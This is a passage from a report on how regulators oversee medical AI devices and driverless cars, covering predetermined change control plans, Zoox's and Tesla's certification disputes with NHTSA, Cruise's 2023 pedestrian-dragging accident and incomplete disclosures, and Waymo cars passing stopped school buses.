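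The manufacturer also needs a quality management system, which is a documented routine for recording design decisions, assessing their risks and testing the fixes. The regulator's specialist believed that most of a product's risks come from how its makers designed it, and that "rigorous processes result in rigorous documentation and rigorous products". This is a sensible approach for an official who cannot check every line of code, since sloppy records are a warning sign. Good records are weaker evidence, because a team can carefully document a bad decision, such as defining sepsis by billing codes when building a sepsis model.

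### Deciding how accurate is accurate enough

Manufacturers have to agree a benchmark for a device's accuracy, but the data scientist in the interviews pointed out that there is nothing to compare a new kind of device with. The benchmark also has to allow for both false negatives, which miss patients who have the disease, and false positives, which refer patients who don't. Adjusting a program to reduce one usually increases the other.

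Suppose a program screens eye photographs for a disease that 200 of every 10,000 patients have, and the manufacturer can choose between two settings. The figures are invented.

| Per 10,000 patients | Sensitive setting | Selective setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sick patients flagged | 95% | 85% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 10% | 3% |
| Sick patients missed | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy patients referred | 980 | 294 |
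| Share of all patients classified correctly | 90.1% | 96.8% |

The selective setting misses 20 more sick patients but avoids 686 needless referrals, so it is the better choice only if missing one patient does less harm than about 34 needless referrals. The data scientist thought false positives could be the more harmful error when a disease progresses slowly and patients return every year. If the program's chance of missing a patient were the same each year, it would miss only four or five of the 30 missed patients again. However, whatever hid the disease in one photograph may hide it in the next, so the manufacturer would need data from repeat visits to support this argument. The argument doesn't apply to a disease that kills within weeks, because the next year's screening would come too late.

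Overall accuracy is not a sufficient basis for the choice, because a program that flagged nobody would classify 98 per cent of these patients correctly. McGarry and colleagues question whether accuracy alone can measure trustworthiness when the acceptable margin of error depends on how the clinic uses the device in its work and how much automation the device's customers want.

The manufacturer's team therefore stressed prospective studies, which follow a device in live use. Their project manager said that engineers understand components "in minute detail" but know less about how they will behave together. That uncertainty extends to how people will use them. For example, Duke's silent trial of Sepsis Watch could not have revealed the problems that arose in nurses' phone calls, because the nurses were not yet making them.

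### Agreeing to changes in advance

The software keeps changing even after approval. The regulator's specialist said that regulatory approval is slower than software development, which affects security patches, usability updates and new training data. In the United States and Canada, the regulators certify devices themselves. The UK and the EU leave much of this work to approved outside bodies, which makes it easier to bring in scarce AI expertise, but the specialist thought that approval lagged behind the development of medical AI under both arrangements. If approval takes months, a manufacturer may have to leave a known weakness in place while it waits.

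Regulators may also limit approval to the hardware on which the manufacturer tested the software. This keeps one company responsible for the whole product. It works less well for a program that runs on many makes of computer, because other companies decide when to update those machines.

A predetermined change control plan is meant to close the gap. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the regulator reviews this plan together with the original device. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024, the plan should contain a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

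In an invented plan for the eye-screening program, the manufacturer states that it will retrain the program on new photographs of adults, taken with the same model of camera. The protocol specifies where the photographs will come from, who will label them, and which tests each new version must pass. For example, the program must still detect at least 90 per cent of cases overall and in every age group. The impact assessment describes what might go wrong, such as photographs from one new clinic distorting the results elsewhere. If the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that the plan covers and that passes the tests, without applying again. It keeps the test results for inspection and tells clinics what has changed.

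| Proposed change | What the manufacturer may do |
|---|---|
| Retrain on 20,000 new photographs of adults; the new version passes every test | Release it under the plan |
| The same retraining, but detection among patients over 70 falls to 86% | Keep the old version |
| Use the program on children, or to detect a second disease | Apply for a new approval |

The plan does not allow the last change, even if the program does the new job well, because the change alters the intended use that the regulator assessed.

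The tests need careful wording. If the protocol only required each version to be no more than one percentage point worse than the one before, five updates could all pass and still lower the detection rate from 92 to 87 per cent. Comparing each version with the original, or setting a fixed minimum, prevents this. The regulator must also trust the manufacturer to run the tests honestly, so the company's integrity matters more under a plan than it would if an official reviewed each update.

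### Whether EU law conflicts with these plans

American manufacturers can use change control plans because Congress in 2022 gave the FDA explicit power to approve them. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guiding principles for the plans with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023. Adding the plans to British device regulations was still a proposal when McGarry and colleagues published in 2024.

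McGarry and colleagues thought that the EU's AI Act might contradict such plans. In their reading, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not a significant modification under Article 43, but Article 3 defines a modification as a change that affects compliance. A device might therefore become non-compliant through a series of small learned changes, each of which had seemed exempt.

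The full text of the Act largely answers this objection. Article 43 exempts only changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The final version of Article 3 also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in that assessment. Together, these provisions allow something very like a predetermined change control plan. Small changes adding up is still a worry, but it concerns how to write a good plan and would apply equally in the United States.

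A conflict seems more likely with the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has its own requirements for approving changes. A manufacturer could satisfy the AI Act and still need an outside body to approve an update under the device rules.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices, do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Manufacturers have longer to prepare, but they have to write plans before anyone has seen how officials will interpret Article 43.

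### Self-certification and exemption for cars

Car makers in most countries need official clearance before they launch a new model. In the United States they can certify it themselves, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) explains. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply.

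Zoox (2022), an Amazon subsidiary that makes driverless taxis, wrote in a letter to NHTSA that a manufacturer must take reasonable care when certifying a vehicle but does not have to submit any evidence, and that NHTSA does not issue approvals. The manufacturer may base its certification on physical tests, computer simulation, engineering analysis or technical judgement, according to Zoox, and NHTSA can test the vehicle and investigate the company afterwards.

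Under self-certification, the regulator therefore has to trust the manufacturer's work at launch. An ordinary car requires little trust, because NHTSA has published test procedures and can repeat the tests. A car with no steering wheel or pedals requires more, because its manufacturer also has to decide which standards apply and how to test controls that are not there. Zoox reported that it had used the agency's procedures as written for 20 standards, made minor adjustments for four, and devised its own way of applying the controls for three more.

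The alternative is a temporary exemption. The manufacturer admits that its vehicle does not meet certain standards and applies for permission to use a limited number anyway. Zoox argued that the standards would keep its vehicle off the market even though it was at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA examines the evidence before commercial service begins and can attach conditions. The agency takes less on trust this way, but the manufacturer has to wait and accept a limit on production.

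### How Zoox changed course

Zoox began by self-certifying its vehicle, a carriage with two rows of seats facing each other, in June 2022. Based on publicly available material, NHTSA thought the vehicle might not comply, so in September it sent the company a Special Order, a formal demand for answers. NHTSA's *Certification* (2025), which closed the case, calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicles when it could have sought an exemption.

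Zoox had invited officials to visit before it certified the vehicle. It answered the order in November 2022, but the answers did not satisfy the agency, which opened an investigation in March 2023 and later inspected two vehicles. In December 2024 the agency gave Zoox a report that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), documented "apparent noncompliances" with eight safety rules.

After further talks, Zoox applied in June 2025 for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles. NHTSA granted it in August and closed the investigation. One condition was that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met all applicable standards.

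Zoox needed a second exemption to charge passengers. NHTSA published the company's application with the confidential parts blacked out, and *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the public until 10 April 2026 to comment. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for the period from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It covers parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, lamps, windscreen wipers and rear visibility.

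Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years but cannot sell them to the public. The company must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep all its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA can adjust these conditions based on how the vehicles behave, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said it could withdraw the exemption over major safety problems.

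Zoox's change of course worked, in that NHTSA moved from disputing its certification to allowing a commercial service. But more than four years passed between the certification and the commercial exemption, and Zoox did not apply for an exemption until an inspection had gone against it. Zoox's conduct was also not the only reason for the outcome, because NHTSA had meanwhile made exemptions easier to obtain, as it notes in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

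### Tesla's Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting every applicable standard. The agency opened an investigation the same day and announced it the next day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine the data and process behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some standards do not apply.

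Tesla maintains that the Cybercab already complies and so needs no exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). An exemption would limit production, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build millions of Cybercabs.

The brake standard is an obvious difficulty. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes its wording from NHTSA's questions: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." NHTSA has also asked about mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car.

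Tesla has not made its legal argument public, but Zoox's 2022 letter shows how a company might defend such a certification. Zoox argued that the law calls for standards that specify performance rather than design, and that NHTSA had interpreted old wording flexibly. In 1999, for example, the agency allowed a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted automatically, although a literal reading of one standard ruled it out. It told the manufacturer that it planned to update the wording and would interpret the standard by its purpose until then. In 2016 it accepted that a car could apply its own brake where another standard required someone to press it.

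These precedents are relevant, but in both cases NHTSA had agreed to the flexible reading. It is now taking a stricter line on cars without controls. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency has begun work on eight changes to the standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, and insists that the existing standards stay in force until it has finished. Zoox told the agency in a letter that it understood NHTSA to regard an exemption as the only way to resolve questions about missing controls. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thinks the Zoox case made this expectation clear to the industry. In remarks quoted by Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026), she took the investigation as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla".

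On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests to answer under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, puts the sum at stake at $139 million. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and the agency extended the deadline by a month, to 30 October. The public version of Tesla's response consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA had announced no decision by 6 November, when Rivers reported this.

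NHTSA's staff can read Tesla's confidential answers, but outside engineers and lawyers cannot check them for mistakes. Zoox also withheld most of its detailed answers in 2022, although its general legal reasoning is public. The public had a chance to comment on Zoox's exemption, but not on Tesla's case before the rides began. NHTSA therefore has to assess Tesla's case without help from outside experts or public comments.

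Meanwhile, Tesla said in October that it hoped to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026 and to start a service in Dallas in November. A finding against the company would become more expensive with every car it builds. Tesla could not fix missing pedals with a software update, the way Waymo fixed its driverless cars after they passed stopped school buses. But NHTSA may change the standards before the dispute ends. Future Cybercabs might then comply without a design change, whether or not Tesla was right to certify the first ones.

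### What neither route tests

NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption without judging its driving software. The agency stated in its decision that it has no performance requirements for an automated system that replaces a human driver, and that it cannot demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) gives the example of stopping distance. The agency can check whether the vehicle stops at least as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but it has no standard for whether the software detects a child in the road.

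Rob Grant, a former executive at several driverless-car companies, told Axios that this helps Tesla, because meeting the standards doesn't depend mainly on how well its software performs. Cathy Chase, who leads a road-safety group, objected that there was "no evidence yet that they're safe". Both could be right, since a car can meet every standard for brakes and lamps and still drive badly.

NHTSA has tried to make up for this through the conditions it placed on Zoox. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes what the agency calls Operational Authorizations, under which a company starts with limited permission and can ask for more as its technology matures. As with a medical change control plan, the regulator does not have to settle everything at launch. A change control plan approves the manufacturer's later changes in advance, but Zoox has to ask again,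 so NHTSA can wait for evidence from the road before it agrees to a wider service.

Most of that evidence will come from Zoox, so the arrangement still depends on honest reporting. A company can lose a regulator's trust over one incomplete account, as Cruise did after one of its driverless cars injured a pedestrian in 2023. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) notes that NHTSA was already investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly. Tesla's Cybercab has no exemption, so the agency cannot add conditions to one or threaten to withdraw it, and has to rely on its general powers to investigate and order recalls.

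Outsiders can also alert NHTSA. In September 2026, someone asked it to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA began evaluating the request on 9 October (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The allegation is unproven, but it concerns a kind of behaviour that neither certification nor exemption examines.

NHTSA is now funding a three-year, $5 million project to develop the first performance standards for automated driving. Like manufacturers of new medical devices, it will have no agreed benchmark to work from. A car programmed to stop in uncertain situations may hit fewer people but block more ambulances, so the agency will have to decide how many needless stops are acceptable for each collision avoided. American law also requires an objective test. If the test used a fixed set of traffic scenes,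 a company could train its software on those scenes and pass without making the software much safer elsewhere.

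## Cruise and the 2023 pedestrian accident

In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission from two California agencies to carry paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver. On 2 October, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials believed the company had left out the worst part of the accident when it briefed them.

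Most of what outsiders know about the accident comes from a report that Cruise and General Motors commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), together with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two documents into a single account in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew safety lessons that the law firm had left out of its scope.

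### The accident

At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had just set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman had stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car then hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

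Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided this second collision, and that the Cruise car might not have been able to either. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking at that moment, but it started about half a second later.

Koopman examines an earlier moment, when the woman was crossing the car's lane and the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so if the car had stayed at 13.5 mph, it would have needed a little over half the room to stop that it needed at 18.4 mph. That would have left up to half a second to react, about as long as the software took. The collision might still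 have happened, but at a much lower speed.

### Why pulling over caused further injury

After hitting the woman, the car stopped for about a twentieth of a second. It then pulled forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with her trapped underneath.

The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. California requires driverless cars to be able to do this. If a sensor fails in moving traffic, the side of the road is usually a safer place to stop than the middle of a lane. But Koopman points out that the term is too strong, because the definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible. Pulling over makes another vehicle less likely to hit the car, but it does not protect a person underneath it.

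The software chose its response by estimating what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. It treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to keep track of the woman as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, and the software wrongly recorded a collision on the side of the car.

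The software classified the impact as a side collision, so it directed the car to stop in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept the position and the car drove on.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the accident. The design was inadequate because it relied on knowing a person's position when the sensors were least able to detect it. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and a wheel spun as her body resisted the car's movement, but the software did not link either sign to a person. It stopped the car because the wheel speeds no longer matched, which it treated as a loss of driving ability. Otherwise the car could have continued the manoeuvre for up to 100 feet. Exponent accepts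 that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Koopman recommends that a car wait for a remote operator before moving after a collision. The Cruise car contacted its remote assistance centre but set off before anyone there could respond. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because residents and city officials had complained about its cars blocking traffic, though the published reports do not confirm this. If he is right, Cruise's response to one trust problem made a rarer and much worse one possible.

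### Who knew about the dragging, and when

The following times come from Quinn Emanuel's report and Koopman's reconstruction.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | Remote assistance staff in Arizona connect to the car within about five seconds, while it is still moving |
| 9:32 p.m. | The car sends them a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 9:49 p.m. | Cruise classes the accident as minor |
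| About 10:17 p.m. | More support staff reach the scene; one of them photographs a trail of blood along the car's path |
| 11:31 p.m. | Cruise moves the accident to its most serious class and pages up to 200 more employees |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video becomes available, but nobody is notified |
| 2:23 a.m. | The photographs are in Cruise's incident database |
| 3:45 a.m. | The director of systems integrity, an engineer, tells a channel of 77 employees that the car moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath |
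| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging |
| 6:28 a.m. | Employees receive a link to the full video |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and leave the company's public statement as it is |

Koopman believes the remote assistance staff knew almost at once. According to notes of interviews Cruise held more than a week later, one operator saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. The notes show that the operators noticed the movement, but they don't quite show that the operators realised she was under the car. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to check.

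The law firm found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging that night, apart from what the photographs showed. Koopman notes that the remote operators were contractors, so this finding does not cover them. The crisis team did not ask for the information, which was in Arizona. The director worked out what had happened from the remote centre's data more than six hours after the accident.

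The crisis team was focused on early news reports that blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. The 14-second video proved those reports wrong. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Just after midnight, the communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the pedestrian, which was true as far as they knew.

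Cruise had first set out to correct a false story about the accident. After the morning meetings, its staff knew that their own account was also false, but they kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact. The head of communications did not want to prompt more news stories and argued that the company had no duty to tell the press anything. On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked directly whether the car had dragged the woman. Cruise did not respond, and Forbes published the allegation the next day.

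### Letting the video "speak for itself"

Cruise briefed several groups of officials on 3 October. At 9:05 a.m., six employees prepared for the first federal briefing, with NHTSA. According to notes from the session, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The group decided to play the full video so that nobody could accuse them of hiding anything. They prepared an answer in case officials asked why the car had moved, but did not plan to raise the subject themselves. Cruise usually briefed regulators this way, showing a video and waiting for questions, on the theory that the video would "speak for itself".

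The director of systems integrity played the video to NHTSA from his home computer, and his internet connection kept freezing it. At least two participants recalled that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Some also recalled him saying that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but nobody added that the car had done this. After the meeting, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

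An hour after the NHTSA meeting began, Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its driverless permits. The two sides still disagree about what the officials saw. The DMV maintains that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the director's computer did not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel thinks that Cruise probably played the full video and that connection faults probably hid the end. Two employees said they had heard that a colleague who attended was relieved the officials had not noticed the dragging.

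Later that afternoon, Cruise showed the same video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, and this time it played properly. One official asked whether "this car moves with the woman underneath it", and Cruise confirmed that it did. The plan therefore worked once, but Koopman notes that these officials had no power over Cruise's permits.

Relying on the video was risky even with a good connection. It had no sound and showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging was visible in only one of them. Some people at the DMV briefing recalled officials looking away in shock when they saw the woman hit. Telling the officials about the dragging aloud would have avoided all these problems.

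Nobody at Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud in the briefings, for several reasons. Cruise's chief legal officer and its vice-president for global government affairs both took part in briefings and said afterwards that they hadn't known about the dragging beforehand. Two of the four employees who met the city officials had never seen the full video, and one described the moment the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning". The people who did know had prepared to answer a question about it, and when nobody asked, they treated the subject as closed. Different employees attended each meeting, and no senior person kept track of what each agency had been told.

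### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blames poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fundamental misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to the government and the public. But it concludes that the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video and discussed the dragging with city officials on the same day, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. In a statement released with the report, Cruise accepted the conclusions and promised to act on every recommendation.

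This finding has limits because the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview any regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that a firm writing such a report resolves ambiguities in its client's favour, although he thinks the basic facts are accurate enough to learn from. The firm also found only that the evidence does not establish intent, which is weaker than finding that there was none.

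The regulators took a harsher view. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* cites a rule against misrepresenting information about the safety of a vehicle's technology. According to the suspension order, the DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. On 10 October, the DMV asked Cruise for footage from nine cameras. Three days later, Cruise showed it footage from six, without the angles that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. Cruise uploaded the full video only after officials objected. At a tense meeting on 16 October, a California Highway Patrol officer told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to tell officials things they had not asked about.

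The CPUC made a similar complaint. A Cruise employee phoned a CPUC analyst on 3 October and did not mention the dragging. He recalled offering to show her the video, but she declared under oath that he had made no such offer. Cruise's internal messages from the following week support his account. Even so, Cruise's written answers to the CPUC on 19 October described the pull-over and left out the dragging, which the CPUC could discover only by watching the enclosed video.

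The written reports to NHTSA are the strongest evidence against Cruise. The agency requires a description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" of an accident. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, which Cruise filed on the afternoon of 3 October. Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved a draft that omitted it. The same deputy general counsel had called the movement the biggest issue that morning. The paralegal then filed the ten-day report without review, stating that there were no updates. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

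In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge over the first report. The charge was providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. The two may differ because the law firm's case for good faith rests mostly on the briefings, where Cruise did try to show the video, while the charge concerned a document. Companies also accept charges to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove what any individual was thinking.

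Cruise had also left details out of earlier crash reports, which confusion on the morning after this accident cannot explain. According to an NHTSA consent order, Cruise reviewed those reports and amended four of them to add details about what the driving system had done.

### Which failure did more damage

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city, and on 2 November it recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would have kept the car stationary in this accident. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, left, as did 11 people directly or indirectly involved in the briefings. In December Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

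NHTSA's consent order in September 2024 required Cruise to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* reports that Cruise also had to meet with the agency every quarter. The criminal case ended in a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise broke its terms. Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000, and the commission approved a settlement of $112,500 in June 2024. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

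Koopman argues that the lack of openness hurt Cruise far more than the accident itself. The claim is plausible, but it does not hold for direct payments alone. The three penalties for poor disclosure total about $2.1 million, while Koopman cites a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the injured woman.

The permits mattered much more than either sum. The DMV said it suspended them both because of the disclosure and because the cars were not safe for the public, and it might have done so on safety grounds alone. Cruise already had little goodwill, since one of its cars had collided with a fire engine in August and the DMV had then made the company halve its fleet.

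The DMV's director had been due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss expanding the service, and he kept the appointment after hearing about the accident. By late October Cruise was hearing that the DMV was furious about the video. Cruise had a software remedy within a month, but before the DMV would consider restoring the permits, it wanted both a technical analysis and a detailed account of why Cruise had not shared complete data at first. The poor disclosure therefore probably made the suspension longer and harder to end. It explains General Motors' exit 14 months later less well, because the company gave commercial reasons that could have applied without any accident.

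Cruise's silence did not cause the woman's injuries, which came from the Nissan and from the design of Cruise's car, but it did put other people at risk. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until they had a fix, and Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. The cars ran with the same fault for three more weeks, while the DMV lacked the facts it needed to judge whether they should.

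### What a team could have done in the first 24 hours

Most of the missed opportunities needed no new technology and only information that Cruise already had.

| When | What Cruise did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Apparently never called the emergency services; a bystander did | Have the remote operator call them |
| First hour | Did not interview the remote operators until the following week | Ask the operators and the staff at the scene whether the car moved after the impact |
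| 2:14 a.m. | Left the full video unnoticed for four hours | Alert the crisis team as soon as the video is ready |
| 6:45 a.m. | Kept telling reporters that the car had stopped at once | Withdraw the line and tell reporters that a correction is coming |
| Morning briefings | Played a video and waited for questions | Describe the dragging first, then show the video |
| 12:40 p.m. | Kept the fleet running unchanged | Pause it, or stop cars from moving after a collision until an operator agrees |
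| 2:37 p.m. | Filed a report that a paralegal had drafted without the key fact | Have someone who attended the crisis meetings check it |
| Evening | Disbanded the crisis team | Keep it until every regulator has confirmed the facts |

The morning briefings were the best opportunity. By 6:25 a.m. senior leaders knew enough to approve a statement such as "After it first stopped, our car moved forward about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath. We don't yet know why." This did not depend on the engineers' full analysis, which was not ready until noon. If one named person had been responsible for this statement and had given it to everyone due to speak to an official, it would not have mattered that each meeting had different attendees. Quinn Emanuel similarly recommends a small crisis team with a clear leader, instead of an online "war room" that more than 200 people had joined and left.

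Cruise could also have corrected its mistake that afternoon. It knew by 11 a.m. that NHTSA had not seen the end of the video, and a phone call would have fixed that. The DMV would have needed a call too, since Cruise employees were already discussing after the DMV meeting whether the officials had understood.

Pausing the fleet was a harder decision. Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare event, and it was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But one injury in five million miles is weak evidence of rarity, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one per million. Koopman thinks a pause should follow any major accident, partly because it shows regulators that safety comes first. If Cruise thought a full pause was too costly, it could have considered a temporary rule that kept cars stopped after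 any collision. More cars would have blocked traffic, which the city already resented, but blocking a lane does far less harm than dragging a pedestrian.

Few of these steps were legally required, and the main requirement was already in force in 2023. NHTSA's crash-reporting order required Cruise to describe what happened after the impact, and Cruise did not comply. In June 2025, NHTSA amended the order to give companies five days to report a serious crash, instead of the one day Cruise had. A company in Cruise's position would still have to report the dragging in writing, but it could do so well after its first meetings with officials. The order does not cover what a company says in a voluntary briefing.

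California's rules also had a gap. The DMV's collision form had space for a description of the accident, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars running under a testing permit. This car was running under a permit for commercial service, so Cruise did not file the form, and the DMV had to rely on the briefing.

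## Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has had a longer dispute with officials than Cruise did. In the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, though no injuries are known. Waymo updated the software in November and filed a recall in December, but some cars kept passing stopped buses. A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked.

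American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. Texas law requires drivers who approach a bus showing these signals to stop and stay stopped.

### How the problem came to light

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. It paused, then drove across the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. A media report led NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency knew of only one incident but thought earlier ones were very likely, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

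The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review footage from its own buses, which carry cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district found 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). The district released the videos, so parents and city officials could see the cars passing while children were boarding. Zohaib Qadri, a city council member, called any failure to stop for a school bus "deeply concerning".

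Waymo was already working on the problem, as it described in its recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its monitoring had detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then passed it. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found a cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

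### Why the cars drove on

Waymo programs its cars not to hold up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The November update prioritised staying stopped over clearing the road.

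This explanation fits the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, which date from 25 September to 14 November. It fits Austin's records less well. The violations the district recorded began in the first week of school, several weeks before the release was in wide use, and at least seven of the 19 are not among Waymo's 12. Some of those seven may have had the same cause without leading to a citation that Waymo could trace. But the cars may also have been passing buses for another reason, which the update would not have fixed.

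An incident in January 2026 had another cause, at least in part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

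The software had stopped the car correctly and sent the agent the right question, so better programming for stopped buses would not necessarily have helped. These findings, from March, are preliminary, and the board had not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. Whatever the reason, a wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car by a minute or so. It might therefore be safer to keep the car still until the bus stops signalling, or to require a second person to agree before it moves.

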